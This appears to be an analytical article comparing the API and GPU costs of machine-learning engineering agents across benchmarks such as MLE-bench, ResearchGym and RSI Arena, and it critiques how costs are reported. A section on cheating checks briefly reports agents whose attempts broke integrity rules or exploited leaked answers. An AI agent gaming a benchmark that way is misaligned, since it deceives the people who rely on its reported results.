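ScienceFlow, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, saves complete copies of its workspace, including code, trained models and intermediate data, so that it can return to an earlier state after an unproductive experiment. A separate controller decides which training jobs may start and stops running jobs that seem unlikely to produce anything useful. It stopped 157 jobs for that reason in the 54 competitions with full logs.

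On the full benchmark, ScienceFlow had an any-medal rate of 70.22% using DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, with a 24-hour limit and up to two GPUs. An appendix to *ScienceFlow* reports the API cost for each competition, averaged over three runs. Each run's cost is counted up to the first result that would have earned a medal, or over the whole run if there was no such result. The table averages these figures by complexity level.

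| Level | Competitions | Any-medal rate | Reported cost per run | Reported cost per medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Lite) | 22 | 80.3% | $0.37 | $0.46 |
| Medium | 38 | 74.6% | $0.69 | $0.93 |
| High | 15 | 44.4% | $2.80 | $6.30 |
| All | 75 | 70.2% | $1.02 | $1.45 |

The cost per medal is based on ScienceFlow's 70.2% average, not the 72% of competitions in which it won a medal at least once. Reaching 72% takes three runs, which cost about $3.06 per competition by Huawei's count, or $4.24 for each competition in which it won a medal.

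The individual costs look unreliable. Eight high-complexity competitions have the same cost, $4.1043. Three medium-complexity ones share $1.6478, and two low-complexity ones share $0.5283. Averages of three separate runs would almost never agree to four decimal places, so these are probably shared estimates. These 13 entries make up half of the total cost for all 75 competitions. For one of them, a May 2022 competition on tabular data, Huawei's team reports a cost of only $0.096 elsewhere in the paper, with the same model, time limit and average score.

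Some costs are also hard to reconcile with the times. ScienceFlow reportedly took 2.5 hours and $0.06 to win a medal for detecting insults, but spent $1.50 in seven minutes on a whale-call competition and $1.06 in 21 minutes on the pizza task. Failed runs could explain a mismatch, because they count towards the average cost but not the average time. But only one run failed across the low-complexity competitions where ScienceFlow won at least one medal, so it can explain at most one of these two high costs. The totals are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

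Even so, ScienceFlow's API cost was far below that of MARS. If a complete run had cost $10 on average, about ten times the reported figure, the cost per medal would have been $14, a tenth of what the 24-hour MARS run cost. Much of this difference comes from the model and caching. On the May 2022 competition, ScienceFlow cost $0.096 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview and $5.81 with GLM-5.1, which scored slightly higher. With Huawei's own openPangu-2.0-Pro, it read fewer input tokens than with DeepSeek but cost $2.45 without a cache discount.

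Huawei's team reports an API cost of only $76 per pass, so excluding GPU costs matters more. The appendix lists 61 competitions with one GPU, six with two and eight with none, which allows up to 1,752 GPU-hours per pass. If a pass uses all of those hours, the GPUs cost more than the API at any rental price above about four cents an hour.

### Why the agent could not have stopped there

ScienceFlow couldn't tell during a run when it had reached its first medal, so the cost up to that point leaves out money the agent went on to spend. It had results only on its own validation data, with no indication of what validation score would correspond to a bronze medal. Huawei's team found the first medal afterwards by grading the saved solutions.

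Suppose a run costs $100, spent evenly over 24 hours. After 4.8 hours, when $20 has been spent, the agent saves a model that would win bronze. The agent cannot tell that it would, so it tries larger models and different features until the time runs out. Huawei's method counts the cost of this run as $20, although the provider bills $100.

The two figures would match only for an agent that could consult the grader and stop at its first medal, as Kapso did.

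The understatement also varies with the success rate. Suppose two agents each make ten runs at $100 per run. Agent A wins seven medals, agent B wins three, and every medal-winning model appears after $20 of spending in its run.

| | Medals in 10 runs | Reported total | Reported cost per medal | Actual total | Actual cost per medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 7 | $440 | $63 | $1,000 | $143 |
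| Agent B | 3 | $760 | $253 | $1,000 | $333 |

Agent A is better value by a factor of 2.3 when the cost of whole runs is counted. Counting only the cost up to the first medal inflates the factor to 4.0, because it removes $80 from every successful run and nothing from a failed one. This reduces the total cost more for agents with higher success rates.

ScienceFlow's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost left out after the first medal. The reported cost averages $1.91 in the 21 competitions where it never won a medal, which count whole runs, and $0.67 in the other 54. If every whole run had cost $1.91, a pass through all 75 competitions would have cost $143 instead of $76, and each medal $2.72 instead of $1.45. This estimate is weak because the competitions without medals include many of the hardest ones and most of the repeated figures, but it suggests that the reported cost could be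 about half of the true cost.

An agent that keeps working after it finds a medal-winning solution can replace it with one that does better on validation data but worse on the test. On the Lite competitions, ScienceFlow's headline medal rate equals the share of attempts that had reached a medal at any point in the 24 hours. Either no run lost a medal, or the headline rate counts solutions that the agent later abandoned.

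### What the cost to a first medal is good for

A buyer can use the cost and time to a first medal to set a time limit. Based on the average times in Huawei's appendix, ScienceFlow reached a medal within 12 hours in 49 of the 54 competitions where it won one. A 12-hour limit would therefore have lost the medals in about five competitions, and it would have saved roughly half of the API bill and GPU time if spending was even throughout the run. A 4-hour limit looks much worse, because ScienceFlow had a medal in only 35 competitions by then, according to the logs. That figure counts a competition if any run had succeeded, so it isn't comparable with the 28.4% for MARS, which Google's team measured under a 4-hour limit.

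Measuring up to the first medal can also show whether a change to an agent speeds up its work. In a competition on toxic comments, the median time to a first medal was 2.1 hours for the full ScienceFlow and 5.2 hours for a version that could not return to saved workspaces. Final medal rates would not show this difference if both versions eventually earned one.

Some buyers can pay little more than the cost of the first success. A company that wants to replace an existing model knows what accuracy it has to beat, so it could test candidates on held-back labelled data and tell the agent to stop as soon as one passes. But the first candidate to pass often does so by luck, especially if the agent has tested dozens on the same small sample. The company would need to require a somewhat higher accuracy or confirm the result on fresh data, and either would add to the cost of a success.

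## Praxist and Claude Code: similar medals at a twelfth of the spend

In August 2026, the Singapore-based company Sapient Intelligence published a comparison of agents that differed in both model and scaffold, whereas Google's team had given all three of its agents the same model. Sapient's system, Praxist, used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The baseline was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum thinking budget.

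*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha et al., 2026) reports the results of running each system once on all 75 MLE-bench competitions.

| | Praxist, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Medals | 60 (80.0%) | 55 (73.3%) |
| Gold medals | 49 | 34 |
| Model spend | $3,054 | $38,370 |
| Spend per competition | $41 | $512 |
| Spend per medal | $51 | $698 |
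| Spend per gold medal | $62 | $1,129 |

Praxist won more medals than Claude Code for about a thirteenth of the money, so it would remove Claude Code from the Pareto frontier. The saving probably didn't come from using fewer tokens, because at Opus prices Praxist's tokens would have cost far more than Claude Code's.

### Rounds of parallel attempts

Praxist runs 12 workers at a time on a competition. Each worker is an agent with its own assignment, such as trying a new type of model or checking whether an earlier gain was real. It writes code, trains a model and produces a submission, which an evaluator scores. Praxist records what the worker changed, what happened and how thorough the test was. It then selects findings for the next round, including useful failures, and gives each new worker only those relevant to its assignment.

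In a competition on toxic comments, for example, a standard training objective scored slightly higher than a more elaborate one in the first round. In the second round, a worker averaged the predictions of the model trained with the standard objective with those of a second copy, then added a third model, and the score rose from 0.98657 to 0.98723. One kind of fourth model lowered the score, but another raised it to 0.98749. The worker reused saved predictions, so it did not have to retrain the earlier models. Praxist's final score was 0.9880, just behind Claude Code's 0.9883.

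Praxist completed 272 rounds, with between one and nine per competition. At 12 workers per round, that is about 44 assignments for each reported result. Li and colleagues do not say how many sessions or submissions Claude Code had.

### Where the two dollar figures come from

Praxist's bill is easy to check because Li and colleagues publish its token counts and prices. It used 110.9 billion cached input tokens, 4.6 billion uncached input tokens and 1.1 billion output tokens. At DeepSeek's yuan prices, these cost 20,695 yuan, which Li and colleagues converted to dollars at the exchange rate of 10 July 2026.

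Some of the work went to a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The published costs imply that Flash handled about 22% of the uncached input and 11% of the output, but almost none of the cached input.

The prices match DeepSeek's advertised standard dollar rates for V4 Pro: $0.003625 per million cached input tokens, $0.435 for uncached input and $0.87 for output. These rates began as a promotion. According to Hexaware's *The Closing Window*, output cost $3.48 per million tokens when V4 Pro launched in April 2026, and DeepSeek then offered 75% off until the end of May. A newsletter, *DeepSWE claims to measure agents better*, later described the cuts as permanent. The price tracker *Öffentliche LLM-API-Preise* lists launch input prices that were also four times as high. At the launch prices, Praxist's bill would have been about $11,400, and Claude Code would have cost 3.4 times as much as Praxist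 instead of 12.6 times.

The cached rate has since risen. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists $0.022 per million tokens for V4 Pro at off-peak times and $0.044 at peak times. Praxist's cached input would cost about $2,400 at the off-peak rate or $4,900 at the peak rate, compared with $409 in the published bill. The *Praxist* project page recommends models with high cache-hit rates for long research runs, so changes in this price especially affect users who follow that advice.

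For Claude Code, Li and colleagues publish only a total of $38,370, without token counts, a price list, cache rates or running time, and they do not mention retries. They call the figure "dollar-equivalent" without explaining the term, which may mean they converted subscription usage into API prices. Readers therefore cannot recalculate the bill from the paper. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to publish token counts to prevent this problem.

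Neither figure includes GPU time. Both systems used H100s and ran up to eight experiments at once per competition. The time limit was 24 hours for 70 competitions and 36 hours for the other five. Praxist's runs lasted about 1,157 hours in total. If eight GPUs were busy throughout, that is 9,260 GPU-hours, and renting the GPUs would cost more than Praxist's model use at any price above 33 cents per GPU-hour. Actual use was probably lower, but Li and colleagues do not report it. If GPUs cost $10,000 for each system, Claude Code's total would be 3.7 times Praxist's.

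Companies with annual revenue of $1 million or more would also have to negotiate a licence fee to use Praxist commercially. Smaller organisations, universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt.

### Praxist's tokens at Opus prices

The published token counts can be used to estimate how much of the gap comes from price. Opus 4.8 seems to have cost about the same per token as Opus 5. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate computers, both models averaged about $5.1 per million tokens at high effort. The table therefore uses the Opus 5 rates given earlier: $0.50 for cached input, $5 for uncached input and $25 for output.

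| | Tokens (billions) | Cost reported for Praxist | Cost at Opus rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 110.91 | $409 | $55,455 |
| Uncached input | 4.60 | $1,736 | $23,013 |
| Output | 1.11 | $909 | $27,705 |
| Total | 116.62 | $3,054 | $106,173 |

Claude Code cost 12.6 times as much as Praxist, even though Praxist used 2.8 times as many tokens, weighted by Opus prices. Praxist cost less because DeepSeek's tokens were so much cheaper. At Opus rates, the same tokens would have cost about 35 times as much, and Anthropic's charge for writing to the cache could add another $6,000 or more to that.

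A rough estimate also suggests that Claude Code used fewer tokens than Praxist. Opus 5 cost an average of $1.16 per million tokens in ReproBridge. At that rate, Claude Code's $38,370 would buy 33 billion tokens, less than a third of Praxist's total.

The scaffold and the reasoning setting affect cost only through the number of tokens of each kind a system uses. Praxist apparently used more tokens, so neither can explain why it cost less overall. Either could still have made Claude Code cost more than necessary.

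A lower reasoning setting would probably have saved some money. On CLASHarness, reducing Opus 4.8 from high to medium effort cut the cost by 10%, and the success rate was 23.8% instead of 22.8%, well within the margin of error. Larger savings are possible in coding. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) lists seven Opus 4.7 runs at high effort that cost $2.22 to $4.66 and four at extra-high effort that cost $4.51 to $6.16. The high-effort runs scored between 39 and 42, and the extra-high runs scored 41 or 42. Neither test covers machine-learning engineering or the maximum setting. But Claude Code would still have cost six times as much as Praxist even if a lower setting had halved its bill without losing medals.

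### Each scaffold on the other's model

Running each scaffold with the other's model would help separate the effects of the model and the scaffold. The table shows what these two runs might cost if each scaffold used the same number of tokens as before.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Praxist | 60 medals, $3,054 | Not run; about $106,000 |
| Claude Code | Not run; at most about $3,300 | 55 medals, $38,370 |

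The $3,300 limit holds whatever Claude Code's unpublished mix of tokens was, because even uncached input, which has the smallest price difference between the two models, costs 11.5 times as much with Opus. If Claude Code's mix resembled Praxist's, the bill would be about $1,100, and Claude Code would need only 22 medals to match Praxist's cost per medal.

Running Praxist on Opus would have been expensive, but cost should not have prevented running Claude Code on DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes instructions for this setup, with V4 Pro as the main model, Flash for subagents and the effort level set to maximum. Praxist used the same two models, and Li and colleagues use the same model label as the instructions, "deepseek-v4-pro[1m]".

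Other researchers do use the same scaffold for every model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific tasks, Terminal-Bench ran Claude Opus 4.8 and models from two other companies in Claude Code. Opus 4.8 solved 10.5% of the tasks, GLM 5.3 solved 8.1% and Kimi K3 solved 7.1%.

It is hard to guess how many medals Claude Code would win with DeepSeek. V4 Pro is probably the weaker model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it passed 67% of 30 coding tasks from DeepSeek's own engineers, compared with 70% for the older Opus 4.5. CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation body, found V4 weaker on some tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including one in software engineering. If the model was weaker, Praxist's medals must be partly due to its scaffold, its many attempts or the way Li and colleagues chose its submissions.

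Claude Code may also be a costly scaffold for a DeepSeek model. *Pi agent is just better* describes a test by the company Composio, which ran V4 Flash in eight scaffolds on 30 tasks. The Pi scaffold solved 20 tasks at $0.028 per success, while Claude Code solved 16 at $0.195, about seven times as much. A cheaper scaffold might therefore be a harder baseline for Praxist to beat than Claude Code.

### Cheating checks and the five-medal lead

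Praxist's lead in medals is much less certain than its cost advantage. Five of Claude Code's results have no score after the benchmark's check for severe cheating, and Li and colleagues counted all five as failures. Two of the five come from the pizza and gesture-recognition competitions, whose data leak the answers.

Praxist had a similar problem in nine competitions, but Li and colleagues discarded the contaminated attempts and everything built on them, and used the best clean attempt instead. Seven of the nine substitutes won medals. If all nine had counted as failures, as Claude Code's five did, Praxist would have finished with 53 medals to Claude Code's 55. If Claude Code had received substitutes and all five had won medals, the two systems would have tied at 60.

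This difference in treatment may exist because Praxist's many workers leave more clean attempts to fall back on. Li and colleagues do not say whether Claude Code had any. Across the campaign, they rejected 90,423 Praxist attempts, 95% of them for breaking the integrity rules. The published token totals appear to include the rejected attempts, though Li and colleagues do not say so explicitly.

Li and colleagues also chose each Praxist submission by taking the clean attempt with the highest official score. Ordinary users don't have these scores, so they should expect somewhat worse results. Praxist's workers may also have seen the scores during the runs. Li and colleagues describe the evaluator's feedback on such tasks as "grader outcomes", but do not say whether it came from the hidden test set. They also do not explain how they selected Claude Code's submissions.

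It is also unclear why 54 of Praxist's 75 runs ended on an "external stop"; the other 21 reached the time limit. If somebody stopped runs because they had already won gold, Praxist's bill would be too low for the same reason as ScienceFlow's.

In the 70 competitions where both systems have a score, Claude Code did better in 36 and Praxist in 33, with one tie. Praxist still won more medals because its scores reached a medal threshold more often. Some of that lead could be luck, since each system made only one pass. If we treat the two sets of 75 results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for Praxist's lead in medal rate runs from about −7 to +20 percentage points.

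None of this changes the cost comparison much. With 53 medals for Praxist and 60 for Claude Code, the costs per medal would be $58 and $640, still an 11-fold gap.

### The case for comparing whole systems

People who buy an agent pay for the model and scaffold together. Claude Code with Opus is an obvious package to consider, since one company makes both parts. Li and colleagues tested Praxist and Claude Code on the same competitions, with the same grader, type of GPU and time limits. For a buyer choosing between these two packages at mid-2026 prices, it hardly matters why Praxist was cheaper.

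The comparison is weaker as evidence for Praxist's method. Li and colleagues built the winning system, chose its opponent and decided which of its attempts were clean. Sapient Intelligence (2026) then advertised the result in its launch announcement as an internal evaluation "under the same evaluation conditions", without mentioning that the two systems used different models.

Another comparison in the same paper has the same problem. On a simulated rocket landing, Praxist reached a 100% success rate for $196, while an optimiser from the company Weco reached 17% for $1,010. The systems again used different models, and also had different time limits. Li and colleagues acknowledge these differences and present Weco as a reference point, not a controlled comparison.

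Someone who already uses Claude Code can switch it to DeepSeek in a few minutes and try that combination, which Sapient did not test, on their own task. Praxist would then be worth its extra tokens and any licence fee only if it performed sufficiently better than the cheaper combination.

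## ResearchGym and RSI Arena: adding GPU time to the bill

The costs published for MARS, ScienceFlow and Praxist leave out the GPUs on which the agents trained their models. When training takes days, the GPUs can cost far more than the tokens. Two 2026 studies, ResearchGym and RSI Arena, give enough figures to include GPU costs.

### ResearchGym: $300 for the model, $360 for the GPU

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym*, a small benchmark based on five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code but kept the datasets, the evaluation scripts and the older methods used for comparison. An agent has to devise its own method and beat the strongest of the older ones. In one task it must teach an image classifier new categories without losing the old ones, and in another it must find a better way to split chemical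 names into tokens. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, and each task has one main sub-task.

The main agent used GPT-5 and had one A100 GPU, 12 hours and $10 of API credit per run. It attempted each task three times. It beat the strongest older method on the main sub-task in only 1 of the 15 runs, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The winning run was on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series. It scored 0.589 on one measure, compared with 0.448 for the older method and 0.463 for the paper's own method, but scored below both on a second measure. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results.

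Garikaparthi and colleagues estimate that running the benchmark costs over $300 in API credits and another $360 for the A100, so the GPU accounts for about 55% of the total. They do not state an hourly rate or say which runs the estimate covers. The 15 main runs could last 180 hours in all, which would imply $2 an hour. But they also tested Claude Code and Codex with a larger budget of $20 and 24 hours per run. Fifteen runs at that budget would use $300 in credits and 360 hours, which would imply $1 an hour.

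At $2 per GPU-hour, 15 runs that each used their full $10 and 12 hours would cost $150 in API credits and $360 in GPU time. The single success would then have cost $510, compared with $150 for the API alone. One success is too few to estimate the success rate, but including GPU time would multiply the cost per success by 3.4 whatever that rate was.

The GPU's share of the bill varies between runs. Agents often left credit unspent while they waited for training, and API costs averaged only $4.31 per main sub-task. But one agent that received a hint on the chemical-names task spent its whole $10 credit in 3.2 hours, during which the GPU would have cost $6.40. A buyer could also rent a smaller GPU. The tasks need at most 12GB of GPU memory, half the memory of the A10 that MLE-bench recommends, and Garikaparthi and colleagues expect the 80GB A100 to make experiments faster without raising scores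 much.

### RSI Arena: ten agents train an assistant

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much larger job. Ten agents, each using a different company's model in the same scaffold, started from a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning that had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, or even to end its answers. They had six days to turn it into something people would find useful. The agents chose the data, wrote the training code and decided which version to submit. Each had 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of API credit, and they shared a cluster of 64 GPUs. In a second stage, each agent received people's votes on its model and had three more days, 500 GPU-hours and $150 to improve it.

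All ten agents produced a working assistant. If that counted as success, every agent would have a success rate of 100%, and its cost per success would equal the cost of its run. Huang, Wang and colleagues therefore asked people to compare the assistants, online and at an AI conference. A visitor typed a question, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one, a tie or neither. Each model's rating is based on these votes, and a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them.

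Voters favored longer answers with more formatting, so the main rating adjusts for length and formatting. After the second stage, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra was about level with NVIDIA's own assistant, at 1,061 to 1,054. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's assistant led 1,134 to 1,041.

The cluster had RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Pricing (November 2026)* (Peterson, 2026) lists rental rates at nine providers, from $1.72 to $5.50 per GPU-hour with a median of $3.03. Each total in the table is the agent's API cost plus the cost of its GPU-hours from both stages at the median rate. The ratings are from the second stage, and rank 1 is the cheapest.

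| Agent | Rating | API cost | GPU-hours | Total cost | Rank by API cost | Rank by total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,061 | $405 | 894 | $3,114 | 9 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1,030 | $29 | 1,135 | $3,468 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1,019 | $188 | 1,516 | $4,781 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,008 | $444 | 423 | $1,726 | 10 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 993 | $67 | 1,076 | $3,327 | 3 | 5= |
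| Step 5 Preview | 992 | $83 | 1,071 | $3,328 | 5 | 5= |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 986 | $11 | 29 | $99 | 1 | 1 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 971 | $117 | 1,201 | $3,756 | 6 | 8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 958 | $170 | 1,481 | $4,657 | 7 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 929 | $77 | 959 | $2,983 | 4 | 3 |

API calls account for $1,591 of the $31,240 total, or 5%. The agents' ranking by API cost is only weakly related to their ranking by total cost, with a rank correlation of about 0.2 (1 would mean the same order). Grok 4.7 had the largest API bill but was the second cheapest overall, because it used fewer than half as many GPU-hours as any other agent except Gemini 3.8 Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash was the second cheapest by API cost but the seventh cheapest overall.

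Including GPU time also changes the Pareto frontier. By API cost alone, the frontier consists of Gemini, MiniMax and Astra. With GPU time included, Grok joins the frontier and MiniMax drops out, because Astra costs less than MiniMax and has a higher rating. Gemini, Grok and Astra are on the frontier at both the lowest and the highest rates in Peterson's list.

Grok's place there is uncertain. Each agent ran only once, and the 95% interval for Grok's rating, 969 to 1,046, overlaps heavily with Gemini's, 948 to 1,022. Grok also ran out of API credit in the first stage with 698 GPU-hours unused, so the credit limit may have kept its GPU bill down.

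Gemini's cost was low because the agent ended its first stage after 12 hours, once its model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test that Gemini had put together. Astra's model should win 61% of votes against Gemini's, but it cost $3,015 more. Across all ten agents, total cost and rating were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.04.

### The GPU price at which two agents cost the same

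Suppose two agents succeed equally often. Agent A spends $10 on tokens and uses 24 GPU-hours per run, while agent B spends $40 and uses 4. If a GPU-hour costs *g* dollars, they cost the same when

10 + 24*g* = 40 + 4*g*

which gives *g* = $1.50. At $1 an hour, A costs $34 and B $44. At $3 an hour, A costs $82 and B $52. A comparison of API costs alone would favor A at any GPU price.

If the agents have different success rates, the comparison should use cost per success. With *T* for the token cost of a run, *H* for its GPU-hours and *R* for the success rate, the break-even price is

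*g* = (*R*_A × *T*_B − *R*_B × *T*_A) / (*R*_B × *H*_A − *R*_A × *H*_B)

If A succeeds in 60% of runs and B in 40%, the break-even price rises to $2.78, because A's extra GPU time now yields more successes. A negative break-even price means one agent is cheaper per success at every GPU price.

If we ignore the difference in rating, the break-even price for Astra and MiniMax in RSI Arena is $1.56. The cheapest provider charges $1.72, so a modest discount could make MiniMax the cheaper agent.

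GPU time also matters when choosing a time limit. Raising the limit for MARS from 4 to 24 hours cost $346 in API charges for each additional medal. It also allowed 20 more GPU-hours per competition, or 136 per additional medal. At $2 an hour, the GPU time would add $272, for a total of about $618 per additional medal.

### Paying for GPUs that are waiting

Someone who reserves a GPU pays for every hour, even when the GPU is idle, as it often is while the language model decides what to do next. On MLE-bench tasks, *IdleSpec* (2026) found that running tools, including training, took more than 12.5 times as long as the model's reasoning. If an agent never reasons while a tool is running, reasoning would leave the GPU idle for at most about 7% of the run.

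If the model took five times as long to respond and nothing else changed, the idle share would rise from 7% to 29% and the run would take 30% longer. Rate limits, which are often strict on free tiers, have the same effect. Waiting an extra minute before each of 300 calls would add five hours, or about $15 at $3.03 an hour, which would outweigh a $10 saving on tokens.

If the run has a fixed time limit, the waits don't raise the GPU bill, but they leave less time for experiments, which may lower the success rate.

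Published running times can leave out these delays. Garikaparthi and colleagues exclude time spent retrying after rate limits from the times they log, though they say it can be large. They set Codex to retry up to 30 times, with waits of up to an hour. Anyone renting the GPU would still pay for it during those waits.

Agents also waste GPU time by misjudging the state of a training run. In one ResearchGym run, Claude Code kept checking a training log for eight hours after the log had stopped changing. The training had crashed, but Claude Code noticed the stuck timestamp, guessed that the output was buffered and kept waiting. At $2 an hour, the mistake would have cost $16 in GPU time and very little in tokens.

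*ComputeWise* (2026) measured how much time agents waste in this way. In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose the best of nine optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. A run used about $2 of tokens and $520 of GPU time. Across the benchmark, agents without extra help left GPUs idle for 26% of the time and spent another 22% on unnecessary work. If the $520 run had the same shares of waste, about $250 would have been wasted, over 100 times the cost of the tokens. The benchmark therefore scores agents by the time they take to reach a correct answer. Scoring them by how busy they kept the GPUs would reward unnecessary experiments.

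GPU idle time depends on the task and on how agents share GPUs. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), the same agent kept four GPUs busy during most of a pre-training task but barely used its single GPU when building a scaffold. In *Athanor* (2026), agents submit training jobs to a shared system and use no tokens while they wait for the results. GPUs were idle for lack of work from their agents in less than 1% of GPU-hours. Even so, GPUs accounted for $10,800 of the $11,800 total cost.

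RSI Arena also deducted GPU time from an agent's budget only while its jobs held GPUs, so thinking between jobs used none of the budget. The cluster's owner, however, pays for idle GPUs too. At one point, four MiniMax jobs reserved so much system memory that four other GPUs on the same machine could not be used, and a GLM-5.3 job had to wait. Those four idle GPUs did not count against MiniMax's budget. Someone renting all 64 GPUs for both stages would pay for 13,824 GPU-hours, 41% more than the agents' jobs used.

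### One total or two columns

A buyer who rents GPUs needs the total of API and GPU costs to choose an agent. In RSI Arena, a buyer who compared only API costs would have avoided Grok, the second cheapest agent overall. With the total, a buyer can also see where savings are possible. Halving every agent's token prices would have cut the RSI Arena bill by less than 3%, while using 10% fewer GPU-hours would have cut it by more than 9%.

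The argument for separate columns is that readers pay very different prices for the same GPU. The most expensive provider in Peterson's list charges more than three times as much as the cheapest. Buying the card costs $16,000, or about $0.61 an hour over three years of continuous use, excluding electricity and the rest of the computer. At that rate, MiniMax would cost $720 and Astra $949, so MiniMax would return to the frontier. A university whose GPUs would otherwise be idle might reasonably count little more than the electricity. A published total that assumes $3.03 an hour would mislead both the buyer and the university unless they could separate the GPU cost from the rest.

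Separate columns are therefore safer, since a reader can add them up but cannot split a total without knowing the GPU-hours or the rate. The GPU column has to include the hardware used and whether the hours are those reserved, those held by jobs or those spent computing. In *Athanor*, GPUs were computing for only about 75% of the available hours.

By contrast, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports about 2,400 GPU-hours over ten weeks but includes no systematic token log, only an estimate that the agent used tens of millions of tokens.

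Researchers who also want to give a total could use a published reference price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indexes of rental prices for the H100, A100 and B200. Reporting the index value and its date would let later readers update the total as rents change, but the indexes do not cover the GPUs used in RSI Arena.

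## What price to put on free tiers, subscriptions and small open models

The API column can also be filled in several ways when the researcher paid little or nothing for the model. Suppose an agent uses an open-weights model that a provider is giving away for a few weeks. The column could show the $0 the researcher paid, the provider's list price if it also sells the same tokens on a paid plan, the lowest price among other companies that host the model, or the cost of the hardware and electricity needed to run it on one's own GPU. For a closed model such as Gemini, the choice is usually between the amount paid and the list price.

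### Free tiers in late 2026

Gandhi and colleagues used Gemini Pro for free in 2024. Putting a price on it cut BudgetMLAgent's cost advantage over GPT-4 from 17-fold to 8-fold. In August 2026, Google listed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model in the same line, as unavailable on the free tier. The smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash was still free in October. Its paid tier cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, and both prices were due to double on 1 January 2027.

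Google limits requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day, and exceeding any of these produces an error. The limits apply to a whole project, so creating more API keys doesn't help. Google doesn't publish or guarantee the free limits for each model, and users have to look up their own in AI Studio, its developer tool. In a forum post, *Gemini 3.8 Flash Free Tier 20 RPD Is Too Limited*, one user reported daily limits of 20 requests for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 500 for Flash-Lite, a cheaper model.

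Free limits can also shrink. A table in *Reached the Rate Limit AGAIN*, another thread on Google's forum, lists 250 free requests a day for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nikky later reported a free-tier limit of 20 for the same model in *I am getting a continuous 429 Resource has been exhausted error*. An error message in *Gemini api requests failing on a brand new api key?* shows a free limit of zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These posts concern individual accounts, so they are weak evidence of Google's general policy. But they suggest that a researcher who runs a benchmark for free one year may not be able to repeat it for free the next.

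Free access also comes with conditions on data. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow the company to use prompts and responses from unpaid services to develop its products and machine-learning technologies, and human reviewers may read them. Google does not use paying customers' content to improve its products, so a hospital with patient records would probably have to pay. Researchers with a private benchmark should be wary too, because its tasks could end up in a later model's training data.

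OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model hosts, allows 50 requests a day to free models, or 1,000 once the user has bought $10 of credit. Failed requests count towards the limit, so an agent's automatic retries use it up. Opening more accounts does not raise the limit. According to its *Pricing* page, OpenRouter offers more than 25 free models, and a request for a withdrawn model returns an error.

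Some free offers are temporary. In June 2026, OpenCode's *Zen*, a service that sells access to models for coding agents, had four free models, all "for a limited time". The providers could use data from all four to improve their models or products. One was Big Pickle, a "stealth" model whose developer had not identified itself. Nobody could look up a list price for Big Pickle or find another host for it.

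### How long 600 calls take

The 24-hour MARS run averaged 595 model calls per competition, so 600 is a realistic number for a long run. The table shows how long 600 calls would take at each daily limit, and how long one pass through all 75 MLE-bench competitions would take at 600 calls each, assuming no calls fail.

| Free access | Requests a day | One run | 75 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google | 20 | 30 days | 6.2 years |
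| OpenRouter, no purchase | 50 | 12 days | 2.5 years |
| Flash-Lite, from Google | 500 | 2 days | 90 days |
| OpenRouter, after buying $10 of credit | 1,000 | 1 day | 45 days |

Waiting saves little money. If Gemini 3.8 Flash used as many tokens as MARS did, the run would cost about $24 on the paid tier without caching, or $47 from January. Spreading the run over 30 days to avoid the $24 charge saves 80 cents a day, and keeping a rented GPU idle in the meantime would cost far more.

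A daily limit on requests also favors scaffolds that make fewer, longer calls. At 20 requests a day, AIDE's 294 calls would take 15 days and the 122 calls of the 4-hour MARS run would take seven, even though AIDE sends fewer input tokens.

The limits can change the success rate too. An agent on the free tier of Gemini 3.8 Flash could make at most 40 calls within MLE-bench's 24-hour limit, 20 before the daily count resets and 20 after. If researchers measure a medal rate over 600 calls on a paid account and then report a cost of $0 because a free tier exists, they describe a run that nobody could do for free. The price and the success rate have to come from the same conditions.

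### Recording $0 and counting the tokens

Researchers who used a free model can report both what they paid and how many tokens they used, so that readers can calculate the cost at another price. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a cybersecurity task with five models, two of which were free. It lists the API cost of both free models as $0.00 but also reports their average token use per run, which was 2.3 million for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 3.1 million for MiMo-V2.5.

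OpenCode's June price list makes it possible to estimate what the DeepSeek runs would have cost. It has a paid version of V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens, $0.03 for cached input and $0.28 for output. An average run used 2,281,775 input tokens and 17,493 output tokens. The published input figure combines cached and uncached tokens, so the calculation gives a range:

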